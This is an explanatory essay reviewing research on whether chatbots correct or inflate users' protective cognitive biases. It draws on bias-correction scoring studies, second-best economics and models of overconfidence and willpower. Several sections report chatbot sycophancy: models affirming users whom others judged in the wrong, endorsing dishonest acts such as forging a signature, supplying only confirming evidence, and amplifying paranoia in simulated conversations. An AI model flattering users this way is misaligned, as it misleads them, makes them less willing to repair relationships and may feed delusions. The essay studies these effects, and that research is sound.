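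That message tests anthropomorphism. The other biases were overtrust, attribution bias, the illusion of control, the just-world belief and the fundamental attribution error. Overtrust here means relying on a chatbot for major life decisions, and attribution bias means being too quick to explain behaviour by a trait such as laziness. The researchers use "fundamental attribution error" to mean blaming other people's failings on their character and one's own on circumstances.

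Two cognitive scientists scored each reply from 0 (potentially harmful) to 5 (excellent). A clinical psychologist who specialises in CBT then reviewed the replies twice, once for each scientist, so the psychologist's scores made up half of the final score. If the scientists gave a reply 4 and 3 and the psychologist gave it 2 both times, its final score was (4 + 3 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.75.

| Bias | Therapeutic chatbots | General-purpose chatbots | Agreement between raters (κ) |
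|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 2.78 | 3.72 | 0.457 |
| Overtrust | 2.05 | 4.48 | 0.601 |
| Attribution bias | 2.25 | 3.53 | 0.547 |
| Illusion of control | 1.95 | 3.58 | 0.361 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 2.04 | 4.25 | 0.417 |
| Just-world belief | 1.98 | 4.29 | 0.479 |

The general-purpose chatbots did better than the therapeutic ones on every bias. GPT-4 had the highest average, 4.52, and Wysa typically scored lowest. But Gemini Pro averaged only 2.93, which is closer to the therapeutic chatbots' overall average of about 2.2 than to GPT-4's. The choice of model seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it was built for therapy.

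The therapeutic chatbots were also inconsistent. Their scores for the illusion of control had a standard deviation of 1.80 on a scale from 0 to 5, so replies ranged from nearly useless to good. Rządeczka and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately limit how much these products restructure users' thoughts, for legal and ethical reasons. If so, the products sold as therapy were the least likely to talk anyone out of a helpful bias, and the original warning applied better to the general-purpose models.

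The last column of the table shows how far the raters agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual way of calculating this statistic treats a 4 and a 5 as being as far apart as a 0 and a 5, so the raters may have been closer than the figures suggest. They agreed least about the illusion of control, a bias that some psychologists consider healthy. They may have had different ideas of what a good reply to it would be, though the study can't show this.

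Each chatbot answered only 30 messages about biases. Newer models have since replaced all three general-purpose chatbots, and Wysa has added generative AI, so the scores apply to an earlier generation.

### What earns a high mark

The scale is based on the assumption that a bias should be corrected, preferably permanently. For the illusion of control, the chatbot was supposed to give the user a more realistic idea of how much they could influence and how much was chance. For the patient who excuses her own faults, it was supposed to encourage a more balanced view.

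One criterion for a 0, the lowest score on the scale, is that the reply fails to recognise or address the bias. If a chatbot had tactfully left alone a cancer patient's belief that her diet was keeping her well, the raters could not have known that it had identified the bias, and they would probably have given the reply a low mark.

Some highly rated replies took away nothing comforting. Some people blame their own behaviour on laziness when circumstances explain it better, and correcting them should raise their self-esteem, as it would for Leo. Discouraging overtrust protects users from bad advice. But comfort can come from the other three biases, which are the illusion of control, the just-world belief and the habit of excusing oneself.

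The second premise is that chatbots which reduce bias also reduce protective biases. It would fail if chatbots corrected harmful biases but spared comforting ones. In a rough check using the scores, the general-purpose chatbots averaged 4.04 on the three potentially comforting biases and 3.91 on the other three, so they showed no sign of sparing the comforting ones. The therapeutic chatbots averaged 1.99 on the potentially comforting biases and 2.36 on the others. They were slightly worse at correcting the comforting biases, but with scores this low, some of their replies may have encouraged the bias instead of tactfully ignoring it.

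Rządeczka and colleagues also scored how well the chatbots recognised the patient's feelings, and even the general-purpose models did poorly. On the fundamental attribution error, the general-purpose models averaged 4.25 for correcting the bias but only 2.67 for recognising emotion. The raters agreed much less about the emotion scores (κ between 0.09 and 0.25). If those scores are roughly right, these models were good at arguing against a belief but bad at noticing how much it meant to someone, which would be worrying if the belief were protective.

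None of this shows that a real user would have become less biased, let alone lost self-esteem. The researchers doubt that pointing out a bias is enough to change how people feel or behave, and they think an overly rational explanation may alienate people.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

The scripted patients stated their biases openly, and some nearly asked to be corrected. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel with her sister is more likely to describe it from her own point of view and hope for support.

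Chatbots often provide that support. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models for what they call social sycophancy, affirming a user's actions, views or self-image too readily. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

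The models also responded to 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. A typical model clearly endorsed or clearly objected to the action in only about a fifth of its replies. Among replies that did one or the other, 47% endorsed the action.

The chatbots may have sided with the Reddit writers because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that wrote them. This explanation is more likely than the chatbots having heard only one side of the story, because the forum's members had read the same posts and come to the opposite conclusion.

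The largest effects on users came from two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's quarrel. In a third, more realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own, over eight rounds, with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to it rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had talked to the approving chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

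The experiment can't show that flattery alone raised people's opinion of their own conduct by a point, because it had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers left one out because they had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The approving chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, the disapproving one may have made them less sure, or both may have happened. If disapproval caused much of the difference, the experiment is evidence for the second premise, because it would show that a chatbot can lower someone's favourable view of her own behaviour in one short conversation.

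### Three weeks of flattery

A longer experiment did include a neutral chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 American adults. Some had no chatbot, and the others each had 12 conversations with one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, and the challenging version looked for flaws in them. For the neutral version, the researchers used a second run of the model to remove any approving language from the replies. The conversations were about possibly unwise things the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

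Before and after the three weeks, participants compared themselves with the average person. Those who had been flattered did not rate themselves significantly higher than those with the neutral chatbot, with a tiny difference of 0.06 standard deviations. When they compared themselves with particular people in their lives, the difference was 0.11, also not significant. Users seem to have enjoyed the compliments without changing their opinion of themselves much. In a separate experiment with 391 people, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt it gave them much more validation and recognition of their strengths than the neutral one did (0.73 standard deviations).

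The flattered participants were more certain of their views than the challenged ones, but no more certain than those who used the neutral chatbot. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, users blamed the other person in a conflict no more after a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. These results suggest that criticism may have caused much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. But if people hear neutral replies as agreement, Ibrahim and colleagues underestimated the effect of flattery, because both groups felt that the chatbot was on their side.

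The results for the challenging chatbot are also relevant to the warning. If people depended heavily on their favourable beliefs, three weeks of having their reasoning challenged should have made them feel worse. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging conditions over the whole study, although the flattered participants felt better straight after their conversations. This is the closest any of these experiments came to testing whether correction hurts people, and the result is mildly reassuring. However, the challenging chatbot questioned people's plans and opinions more than their worth, and the participants came from the general population, not a clinic.

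*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found clearer signs of inflated self-views in a set of experiments where 3,285 people had short conversations, mostly about political issues. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the first experiment assigned 1,083 Americans to discuss gun control with ordinary GPT-4o, a version that agreed with them or a version that challenged them, or to chat about owning dogs and cats. Later experiments used other topics and newer models, including GPT-5.

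The agreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also raised people's ratings of their own intelligence, empathy and other good qualities compared with the average person's. They didn't have to mention the user's intelligence to have this effect, since people may feel cleverer after hearing approval of their political opinions.

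The self-ratings may have risen here but not over three weeks because the boost fades. Taylor and Brown thought that people's opinion of themselves recovers after criticism, and it may also fall back after praise. The topics also differed, and it is easier to feel superior after discussing gun control than after discussing a plan to stop getting enough sleep. Rathje and colleagues provide the best evidence that chatbots can inflate favourable self-views, while Ibrahim and colleagues give some reason to think the effect is small or temporary for most people.

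### How agreement turns into conviction

A chatbot can strengthen a user's false belief by repeatedly supplying evidence that fits it, even without complimenting the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why this would mislead even a perfectly rational user.

Suppose the office manager thinks she is equally likely to be better at her job than most or average at it, and that 80% of the things she does at work go well if she is better and 50% if she is average. Each success she thinks of should multiply the odds that she is better by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

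If the chatbot helps her remember four successes, the odds rise from 1 to 1.6⁴, or about 6.6, and she becomes 87% sure that she is better than most. If she is average and the chatbot had instead picked four pieces of her work at random, it would typically have picked two successes and two failures. The odds would then have fallen to 1.6² × 0.4², or about 0.41, and she would have been only 29% sure. Her arithmetic is correct both times, but in the first case she mistakes a selection of flattering examples for a fair sample.

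The researchers tested this idea by asking people to find a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. People who used an unmodified GPT model became slightly more confident between the first and third rounds, by 5.4 points on average, but very few of them found the rule. Of those who instead saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the rate with the unmodified model. The unmodified model behaved much like one that the researchers had told to provide confirming examples.

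The same calculation applies to "I ruin everything" if a chatbot dwells on the missed deadline and the quarrel with her sister. Cognitive restructuring should prevent this, because it involves weighing evidence on both sides. But a chatbot trying to cheer her up might look only for evidence against the thought. It could then create a positive illusion while trying to correct a distortion, leaving her with a better opinion of her work than the facts support.

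Other research suggests that chatbots' agreeableness does less damage than one might expect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that conversations with an ordinary model brought people's choices closer together, even though the model's language was measurably sycophantic. If the model had only confirmed what people were inclined to think, those who began with opposite opinions would have moved further apart. People's choices also became more accurate on questions with a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the convergence, so flattery had some effect, but less than the information in the replies.

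That is less reassuring for people's beliefs about themselves. A chatbot may have far more information than the office manager about medicine or history, but its only information about her work is what she has told it, so it has nothing else to correct her with.

### Belief amplification

The effect of agreement could build up over a long conversation. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this bidirectional belief amplification in *Technological folie à deux*. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

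On their account, it starts when a user expresses a belief and the chatbot agrees, fluently and confidently. The user takes this as the opinion of a knowledgeable outsider, becomes more convinced, and states the belief more strongly in the next message. Because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, the stronger wording makes its next reply more extreme. A friend who heard the same story every evening might eventually object or change the subject, but if a chatbot objects, the user can argue until it gives in or start a new conversation.

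To see whether this could happen, the researchers simulated 300 conversations between two copies of the model GPT-4o-mini. One played an employee with some degree of paranoia who was worried about an incident at work. The other played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, ranging from encouraging the paranoia to asking curious questions. Over ten turns, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other.

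This shows that a language model adapts to the paranoia in a user's messages, but not that a person would respond to the chatbot as the simulated user did. The researchers had also instructed some of the simulated chatbots to feed the paranoia. Two of the researchers, both clinicians, report seeing similar patterns in British patients with emerging psychosis or mania. They can't tell from these cases whether the chatbot made the patients ill or whether people who were becoming ill talked to it more.

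Paranoid beliefs are not flattering, but people in a manic state often overestimate their own abilities. A chatbot that agreed with everything they said could push their favourable self-view far beyond the moderate illusions that Taylor and Brown defended.

An agreeable chatbot's response to people who think badly of themselves is harder to predict. If the office manager writes "I ruin everything", the chatbot could agree with her or reassure her that she doesn't. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I think I did something wrong", and a model that answers, "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user but still flatters them. A reply like that would spare the office manager's feelings, but it would be bad advice if she really had treated her sister unfairly. The simulated conversations about paranoia suggest that a chatbot may instead agree with the negative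 belief, especially after many gloomy messages.

People can also lose an inflated self-view when they realise where it came from. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' posts about ChatGPT, found that some people lost motivation and began to doubt their work after discovering that their confidence was based on flattery. Others defended the flattery, including someone who had supported severely depressed people and thought that affirmation helped them heal. People who post about this are probably not typical users, but their experiences suggest that a chatbot could damage someone's self-esteem by first inflating it, a risk that the original warning doesn't mention.

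### What trials of therapy chatbots measure

In most of these experiments, people talked to general-purpose models about politics or everyday problems. Randomised trials of therapeutic chatbots should be a better guide to what happens in therapy, but they have rarely measured the beliefs in question.

In *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, Im and Woo reviewed 14 studies, ten of them randomised trials. The main outcomes were depression and anxiety, partly because the reviewers excluded studies that did not report such symptoms, but newer trials have had similar main outcomes. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a group that only filled in questionnaires,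 to test the effects on depression, anxiety and well-being.

The closest evidence about self-views is *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a 2025 meta-analysis of studies with adolescents and young adults. It pooled four measures of negative thoughts about oneself and distress about one's appearance. Chatbot users scored 0.25 standard deviations lower on these than people who received no active treatment (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.34). The average chatbot user scored lower than about 60% of the comparison group.

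That is the opposite of what one would expect if these chatbots generally damaged self-esteem. But the comparison was with people who had no active treatment, so some of the benefit could have come from taking part in a programme. The measures also covered only negative thoughts, so they would not show whether a user who had fewer of those also had a less flattering view of her talents.

Some trials measure favourable beliefs, but they usually treat any increase as an improvement. For example, *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* predicted that a chatbot would increase self-help self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can look after their own mental health, more than a waiting list would. That confidence could be well founded, if the chatbot had taught them something useful, or it could be an illusion of control. The score alone would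 not distinguish the two.

People who do more exercises with a chatbot won't necessarily change. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, people with a generative AI tool engaged more with CBT exercises than people with digital workbooks, but their symptoms were no better after six weeks. The researchers concluded that the tool was as safe as the workbooks. If the extra practice had removed beliefs that many users relied on, their symptoms might have shown some sign of it, though six weeks may have been too short.

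A chatbot designed to help people with conflict may also avoid encouraging the self-righteousness that Cheng and colleagues observed. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) assigned 258 people to either a single session with Amanda, a relationship chatbot, or a writing task about seeing a conflict differently. They report improvements on 13 of 14 outcomes, including communication and relationship satisfaction. Amanda uses the same model that flattered users in other experiments, so a developer's instructions can make a considerable difference.

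None of these trials tested the original warning. To test it, researchers would have to find users with a favourable but false belief, measure whether the chatbot weakened it, and check later whether the users were worse off or had developed another bias.

Researchers who study chatbot harms have focused on problems other than the loss of helpful biases. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 articles. The 32 conceptual articles mentioned 22 kinds of risk, including sycophancy, false information, emotional dependence and users coming to see themselves mainly as patients. This loss was not among them. It may be rare, but a user who gradually became less confident would also be much harder to notice than one who developed a delusion.

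### Erosion or inflation

Ordinary general-purpose chatbots seem more likely to inflate protective biases than to erode them. They side with users far more often than other people do, and most users appear to like it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Oliver rates his work at 8 but gets 4 in his appraisals, and a chatbot would probably agree with him about his manager. Judging by the three-week experiment, this would probably have little effect on his overall opinion of himself.

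Inflation is most dangerous for people who are already losing touch with reality, such as those developing mania or psychosis, although the evidence for this consists of clinical reports and simulations. Among ordinary adults, researchers have not found a group that is clearly more susceptible. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI were not more affected than others.

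Erosion is more likely with a chatbot instructed to challenge its users. Disagreeable chatbots made people less certain of their political views, and GPT-4 was already good at arguing against biases in 2024. A therapeutic chatbot built on a recent model could presumably do the same. This should help most users, because people usually bring a therapist the thoughts that distress them, and those are more often like Leo's than like Oliver's.

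But a flattering belief can also come up in therapy when bad news contradicts it. Suppose Oliver receives another poor appraisal and tells a therapy chatbot, "My manager has it in for me." The thought distresses him, so the chatbot has good reason to examine it. It asks for evidence, and he remembers that his previous manager gave him similar marks. He gives up his complaint, and with it the excuse that protected his high opinion of his work. A chatbot could do this simply by following the steps of cognitive restructuring correctly, without aiming to lower his self-esteem.

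If developers make their models less sycophantic, as Cheng and colleagues want them to, conversations like this one may become more common. Reducing sycophancy would still be worthwhile, because flattery can make people less willing to apologise and may feed delusions. But knowing what happens to people like Oliver once the excuse is gone would become more important.

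## How removing one bias can give another more influence

Suppose Oliver gives up his excuses and accepts that his appraisals are fair. If the original warning is right, a more harmful bias may now "emerge", but Rządeczka and colleagues don't explain where it would come from. Correcting one bias could affect another in at least three ways, which I call unmasking, compensation and spillover.

Suppose a man underestimates how long he takes to pack by 30 minutes and overestimates the queue at airport security by 30 minutes. The two errors cancel out, so he catches his flights. Then a friend shows him the real queuing times, and he misses the next one. This is an example of unmasking, because he is no worse at estimating his packing time than before, but his overestimate of the queue no longer makes up for that error.

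In compensation, one bias grows because another has shrunk. For example, an amateur footballer who accepts that he isn't very good might start to believe that referees are against his team, which he didn't need to believe while he thought he was playing well.

In spillover, correcting one bias shifts others in the same direction. For example, a woman who adds up her receipts and finds that she spends far more on takeaways than she thought may then suspect, correctly, that she also drinks more than she thought. But spillover can also create an error. A singer who learns that she overrates her voice may start to think less of her driving too, which makes her view of her driving more accurate only if she was overrating it.

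| | The second bias after the correction | What an observer would find |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmasking** | Stays the same size | The man's packing estimates are still 30 minutes short, but he has started missing flights |
| **Compensation** | Grows | The footballer blames referees more than before, and similar players whom nobody corrected do not |
| **Spillover** | Shifts the same way as the first | The woman raises her estimate of her drinking, although nobody mentioned it |

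To tell these apart, a researcher has to measure the second bias directly, before and after correcting the first. Someone who judged the man's packing estimates only by whether he caught his flight would conclude that they had got worse. The difference also matters for treatment, because the man needs a better estimate of his packing time, while the footballer may just find something else to blame if he is talked out of blaming referees.

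Correcting one bias does not automatically affect others. In *Giving Debiasing Away*, Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield note that people rarely apply critical thinking skills beyond the kind of problem on which they learned them. Spillover is more likely when one mistake causes another. For example, Oliver may think his manager is unfair because he rates his own work much more highly than she does. If he came to agree with her about his work, he would have no reason to think her unfair, so one correction would remove both biases. Drobner and Orhun (2023), in *The Dark Side of Overconfidence*, planned an experiment with 2,000 people to test whether wrong beliefs about one's ability lead to wrong conclusions about one's circumstances in this way.

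### When two errors cancel out

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a theory that explains unmasking, the theory of second best. A perfectly efficient economy has to meet several conditions, and they showed that if it can't meet one of them, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy. The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* gives the example of a monopoly that charges more than its product costs to make. Suppose the monopoly also pollutes a river. Because its prices are too high, it sells less and so pollutes less. Breaking up the monopoly would lower prices, but the added pollution might leave people worse off.

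In *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, Besharov (2004) applies this theory to people's thinking. He asks the reader to imagine a friend who keeps overestimating how well he will do in exams and business ventures. Teaching him to be less optimistic could lead him to make worse decisions if he has other biases too, even though it seems like the obvious way for a good friend to help.

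One of Besharov's examples is saving for retirement, where people may save too little but also overestimate how much they will need. Suppose a woman thinks she will need £25,000 a year when £20,000 would be enough, and she always saves 80% of what her plan requires. She will end up with 80% of £25,000, which is the £20,000 a year she needs. If a financial adviser corrects her estimate but not her saving habits, she will end up with £16,000.

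Besharov models how much effort a person puts into a project. The person has three biases: he overestimates what his effort will achieve, gives too much weight to the present, and feels regret or satisfaction about how hard he worked. Because all three affect the same decision, many combinations of them lead to exactly the right amount of effort. An observer could measure all three and still not know whether the person was making a mistake. Besharov concludes that even correcting every known bias has ambiguous effects if unknown ones remain.

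He also suggests that a biased person's decisions may be better than one would expect if bad decisions tend to be eliminated. People who have managed well for years may have biases that happen to offset each other. This is less reassuring for users of therapy chatbots, many of whom seek help because they are not managing well.

Besharov judges whether a correction makes someone worse off by comparing their effort with what someone without any biases would choose, leaving out feelings such as regret. He admits that this is questionable, and it is especially so in therapy, where how people feel is usually the main concern. A chatbot could leave Oliver's decisions as good as before and still harm him by making him miserable.

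Removing one of two offsetting biases does not always make matters worse. If the man at the airport had overestimated the queue by 70 minutes, he would have arrived 40 minutes too early. After the correction he would be 30 minutes late, which is a smaller error. In general, when two opposing errors simply add up, removing one increases the total error only if the removed error is less than twice as large as the one that remains. The size of the error isn't all that matters, though, because arriving 40 minutes early is better than missing a flight.

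If both biases push the same way, correcting either one helps, at least until the person reaches the right decision. A gambler who overestimates both her skill and her luck will probably bet less if she becomes realistic about either.

### Oliver's exam

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole worked out how overconfidence could make up for weak willpower. Their simplest case involves a single decision. Suppose Oliver is deciding whether to study for a professional exam. Let *c* be the effort studying takes, *V* the value to him later of passing, and θ his chance of passing if he studies. If he doesn't study, he has no chance.

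Oliver is present-biased, so he gives extra weight to whatever happens now. The model represents this by multiplying the value of future outcomes by β, a number between 0 and 1. It also includes δ, an ordinary discount for having to wait.

When the time comes to study, the effort is immediate but the qualification is still in the future. He therefore studies only if

βδθ*V* > *c*, which means θ > *c*/(βδ*V*).

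A month earlier, the effort and the qualification were both in the future. The present bias reduced both by the same proportion, so it made no difference to how they compared. By his own judgement at that time, he should study whenever

δθ*V* > *c*, which means θ > *c*/(δ*V*).

Let *c* be 1, *V* be 2.5, δ be 1 and β be 0.6. Oliver should study if his chance of passing is above 1/2.5, or 0.40, but he will study only if he thinks his chance is above 1/(0.6 × 2.5), or about 0.67. If he thinks it is in between, he will plan to study and then not do it.

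Now suppose he thinks his chance is 0.7, and a chatbot persuades him to accept the true figure.

| True chance | What he believes | Does he study? | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.5 × 2.5 − 1 = 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, after correction | No | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.3 × 2.5 − 1 = −0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3, after correction | No | 0 |

If his true chance is 0.5, the correction leaves him 0.25 worse off on average, because he gives up on something worth doing. If his true chance is 0.3, it leaves him 0.25 better off. In both cases, his present bias is unchanged, with β at 0.6 before and after the conversation. Oliver closes his books because his overconfidence no longer makes up for that bias, though someone who saw him might think he had become lazier.

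Suppose the chatbot had worked on the present bias first, perhaps by helping him arrange to study with a friend every week. If this removed the bias completely, β would be 1 and he would study whenever he thought his chance was above 0.40. The chatbot could then correct his overconfidence without harm. He would keep studying if his true chance was 0.5 and stop, as he should, if it was 0.3. Reducing the present bias could also be enough, because with a true chance of 0.5 he will study as long as β is above 0.8.

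Oliver's overconfidence therefore protects him when his true chance is 0.5 and he is present-biased, but not once he can make himself study. So whether a bias is protective can depend on a person's other biases as well as on the situation.

In this model, whether correction helps a group overall depends on its members' true chances. Suppose these are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in a large group of people who are all confident enough to study. If a chatbot corrected everyone, 40% would avoid an average loss of 0.50 each, about 27% would miss out on an average gain of 0.33, and the remaining third would study anyway. The group as a whole would be better off. It would be worse off if most of its members had a true chance between 0.40 and 0.67.

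In this model, correcting people who underrate themselves can't hurt them. If Leo thinks his chance is 0.3 when it is really 0.7, correcting him will get him to study and gain 0.75 on average. Bénabou and Tirole show more generally that accurate information can only help people whose confidence is too low for them to act. This result favors cognitive restructuring, which is mainly meant for people like Leo. But if Leo's true chance were 0.5, knowing it wouldn't be enough to make him study. He would need either more willpower or an inflated estimate of his chance.

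An illusion of the right size would cancel out Oliver's present bias. Suppose he always believed his chance was the true chance divided by β. A true chance of 0.5 would feel like 0.83, so he would study, and a true chance of 0.3 would feel like 0.5, so he would not. He would make the right decision every time, like someone with neither bias. The best amount of overconfidence therefore depends on a person's willpower. This might be one reason researchers have struggled to find a single "optimal margin of illusion", though most of them studied how people felt rather than whether they finished what they started.

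### When positive thinking defeats itself

Bénabou and Tirole do not recommend that people simply flatter themselves. They assume that people can forget or explain away bad news but cannot fully fool themselves, because they know they tend to do this. If Oliver can't remember any criticism, he has to ask whether there was none or he has forgotten it.

Suppose Oliver is equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 0.9 chance of passing, or a middling one, with a 0.5 chance. If he is middling, his tutor tells him so. If he remembers what he hears, he will study only if he is strong, so his average result will be (1.25 + 0)/2, or about 0.63.

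If he always forgets the tutor's criticism, he will have no bad memories whichever kind of candidate he is. Since he knows he forgets, he can only put his chance at 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. That is just enough to make him study in both cases, so forgetting helps him by raising his average result to (1.25 + 0.25)/2, or 0.75.

But if strong candidates had a chance of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the halfway figure would be 0.65, which isn't enough to make him study. Because he suppresses bad news, he couldn't trust that remembering no criticism meant he was a strong candidate. He would give up even when he was one and had never been criticized. His average result would be 0, compared with 0.50 if he had remembered everything.

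Bénabou and Tirole compare such a person to a child whose parents praise everything. They conclude that looking on the bright side can help people with weak willpower who face very difficult tasks. When tasks are only moderately hard and willpower is reasonably good, people do better by being honest with themselves. They may still deceive themselves out of habit even though it harms them, and Bénabou and Tirole suggest that a therapist could help them stop. They also point out that cognitive therapy sometimes does the opposite by teaching people to dwell on their successes and explain their failures more kindly.

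The exam example leaves out this reason to correct some flattering beliefs. If a chatbot agreed with everything the office manager wrote, she might eventually stop believing its praise, even when she deserved it. If it had questioned her boast last week, she would have more reason to believe it this week when it pointed out that she had delivered four reports on time.

### Effort after bad news

The link between confidence and effort is the easiest part of the theory to test. In *Looking at the Bright Side*, Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) paid people in a laboratory in Bonn five cents for each slider they moved to the middle of a scale on a computer screen. The screen didn't show the slider's exact position, which made the task harder than it looked. Participants first worked through 20 screens of 11 sliders each and estimated how many they had got right. The researchers told about half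 of them the true figure. Everyone could then do up to 20 more screens and go home whenever they liked.

Of the 176 people in the analysis, 166 were clearly overconfident. They had placed about 18% of the sliders correctly but thought they had placed about half correctly. Those who learned their real score lowered their estimates to 23% by the end, while the others still thought they were getting half right. The informed group also did less work, completing an average of 13 screens, compared with 16 for the others. Their accuracy also fell slightly, from 18% to 15%.

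Because people were chosen at random to receive the information, this is good evidence that correcting overconfidence can make people work less. The researchers considered whether disappointment alone had made people stop, but the changes in belief seemed to account for the drop in effort.

The result is much weaker evidence that the correction harmed anyone. A participant with 18% accuracy got about two sliders right per screen, earning 10 cents for up to 55 seconds of tedious work. Someone who expected to get half of them right would have thought she was earning nearly three times as much. People who left early after learning their actual accuracy may have made a sensible decision. In Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch's basic model, overconfident people work more than is good for them, though the researchers add that in more complicated situations the extra effort could benefit the workers or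 their employers.

The experiment doesn't show whether the participants were like Oliver with a true chance of 0.5 or with a true chance of 0.3. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask people before they started how long they wanted to work, and then check whether those with the most present bias were the ones who gave up.

Confidence can also benefit other people. In *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) used easy and hard general knowledge quizzes to raise or lower people's confidence before they worked in teams. Overconfident people put in more effort and left less of the work to their teammates, and their teams earned more. This is another reason to be careful about judging a correction by its effect on effort. If Oliver works less after a chatbot corrects him, his colleagues may lose more than he does.

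There is also experimental evidence that one bias can offset another. Carpenter and Benscheidt (2019), in *Advanced Counter-Biasing*, used present bias to counteract people's tendency to choke when a lot of money is at stake. One possible explanation is that a present-biased person is less nervous about a large prize if she won't receive it for some time. If so, curing her present bias could make her choke again. But because the researchers deliberately set one bias against the other, their experiment doesn't show that biases often offset each other in everyday life.

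### When confidence leads to coasting

Bénabou and Tirole's main model depends on the assumption that ability and effort are complements, so effort achieves more for people with more ability. Both experiments on overconfidence used tasks of this kind. In the slider task, for example, a skilled person earns more from each extra screen. But when people only need to reach a certain standard, ability can substitute for effort, and a confident person may decide that she doesn't need to try very hard.

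Suppose Nadia needs 20 hours of revision to pass an exam but thinks 10 will be enough. Her overconfidence makes her study too little, and so does any present bias she has. Correcting her overconfidence would help her even if her present bias remained.

Now suppose Petra also needs 20 hours of revision to pass, but thinks she needs 30 because she underrates her ability. She procrastinates and always does only two thirds of what she plans, so she does 20 hours and passes. Underrating her ability protects her from the effects of procrastinating. If a chatbot convinced her that 20 hours would be enough, she might do about 13 and fail. Bénabou and Tirole discuss a similar habit that psychologists call defensive pessimism, in which people play down their past successes to keep themselves working.

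This is a problem for the original warning, which singles out biases related to self-esteem as helpful. If biases can offset each other, some that lower self-esteem may be useful too. They also cause harm that is not included in the model, since Petra may spend weeks worrying about an exam she is well able to pass. A therapist might reasonably correct her belief anyway and help her stick to a timetable.

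### An argument against every correction

The theory of second best shows that removing a bias might do harm, but not that harm is likely. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* criticises the theory as workable on paper but of little use for practical questions, which people have to settle by judging what is plausible. That seems too dismissive, because the theory at least identifies what to look for. But not knowing whether a correction will help or harm is a poor reason for leaving a false belief alone.

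Rizzo and Whitman, who criticize government attempts to correct people's biases, go further and write in a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan that it is a mistake to try to correct a single bias in isolation. Their earlier work, *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking* (2019), lists what policymakers usually don't know, including how biased people are, what people already do about it themselves and how their biases interact.

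If it were never safe to correct one bias without correcting the others, nobody could practise cognitive restructuring, which usually deals with one thought at a time. A therapist would have to leave "I ruin everything" alone in case it was offsetting some unknown bias. *The Epistemology of Second Best*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, extends the same doubts to every attempt to gain knowledge, since a person who learns one more fact is still ignorant of many others, but most people would not accept that as a reason to stop learning.

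The same doubt applies to leaving biases in place. If nobody knows how Oliver's biases interact, his overconfidence may be making up for his weak willpower, or it may equally be making another problem worse. Without that knowledge, there is no more reason for a chatbot to protect his overconfidence than to correct it. Average treatment results and information about the particular person are better grounds for deciding.

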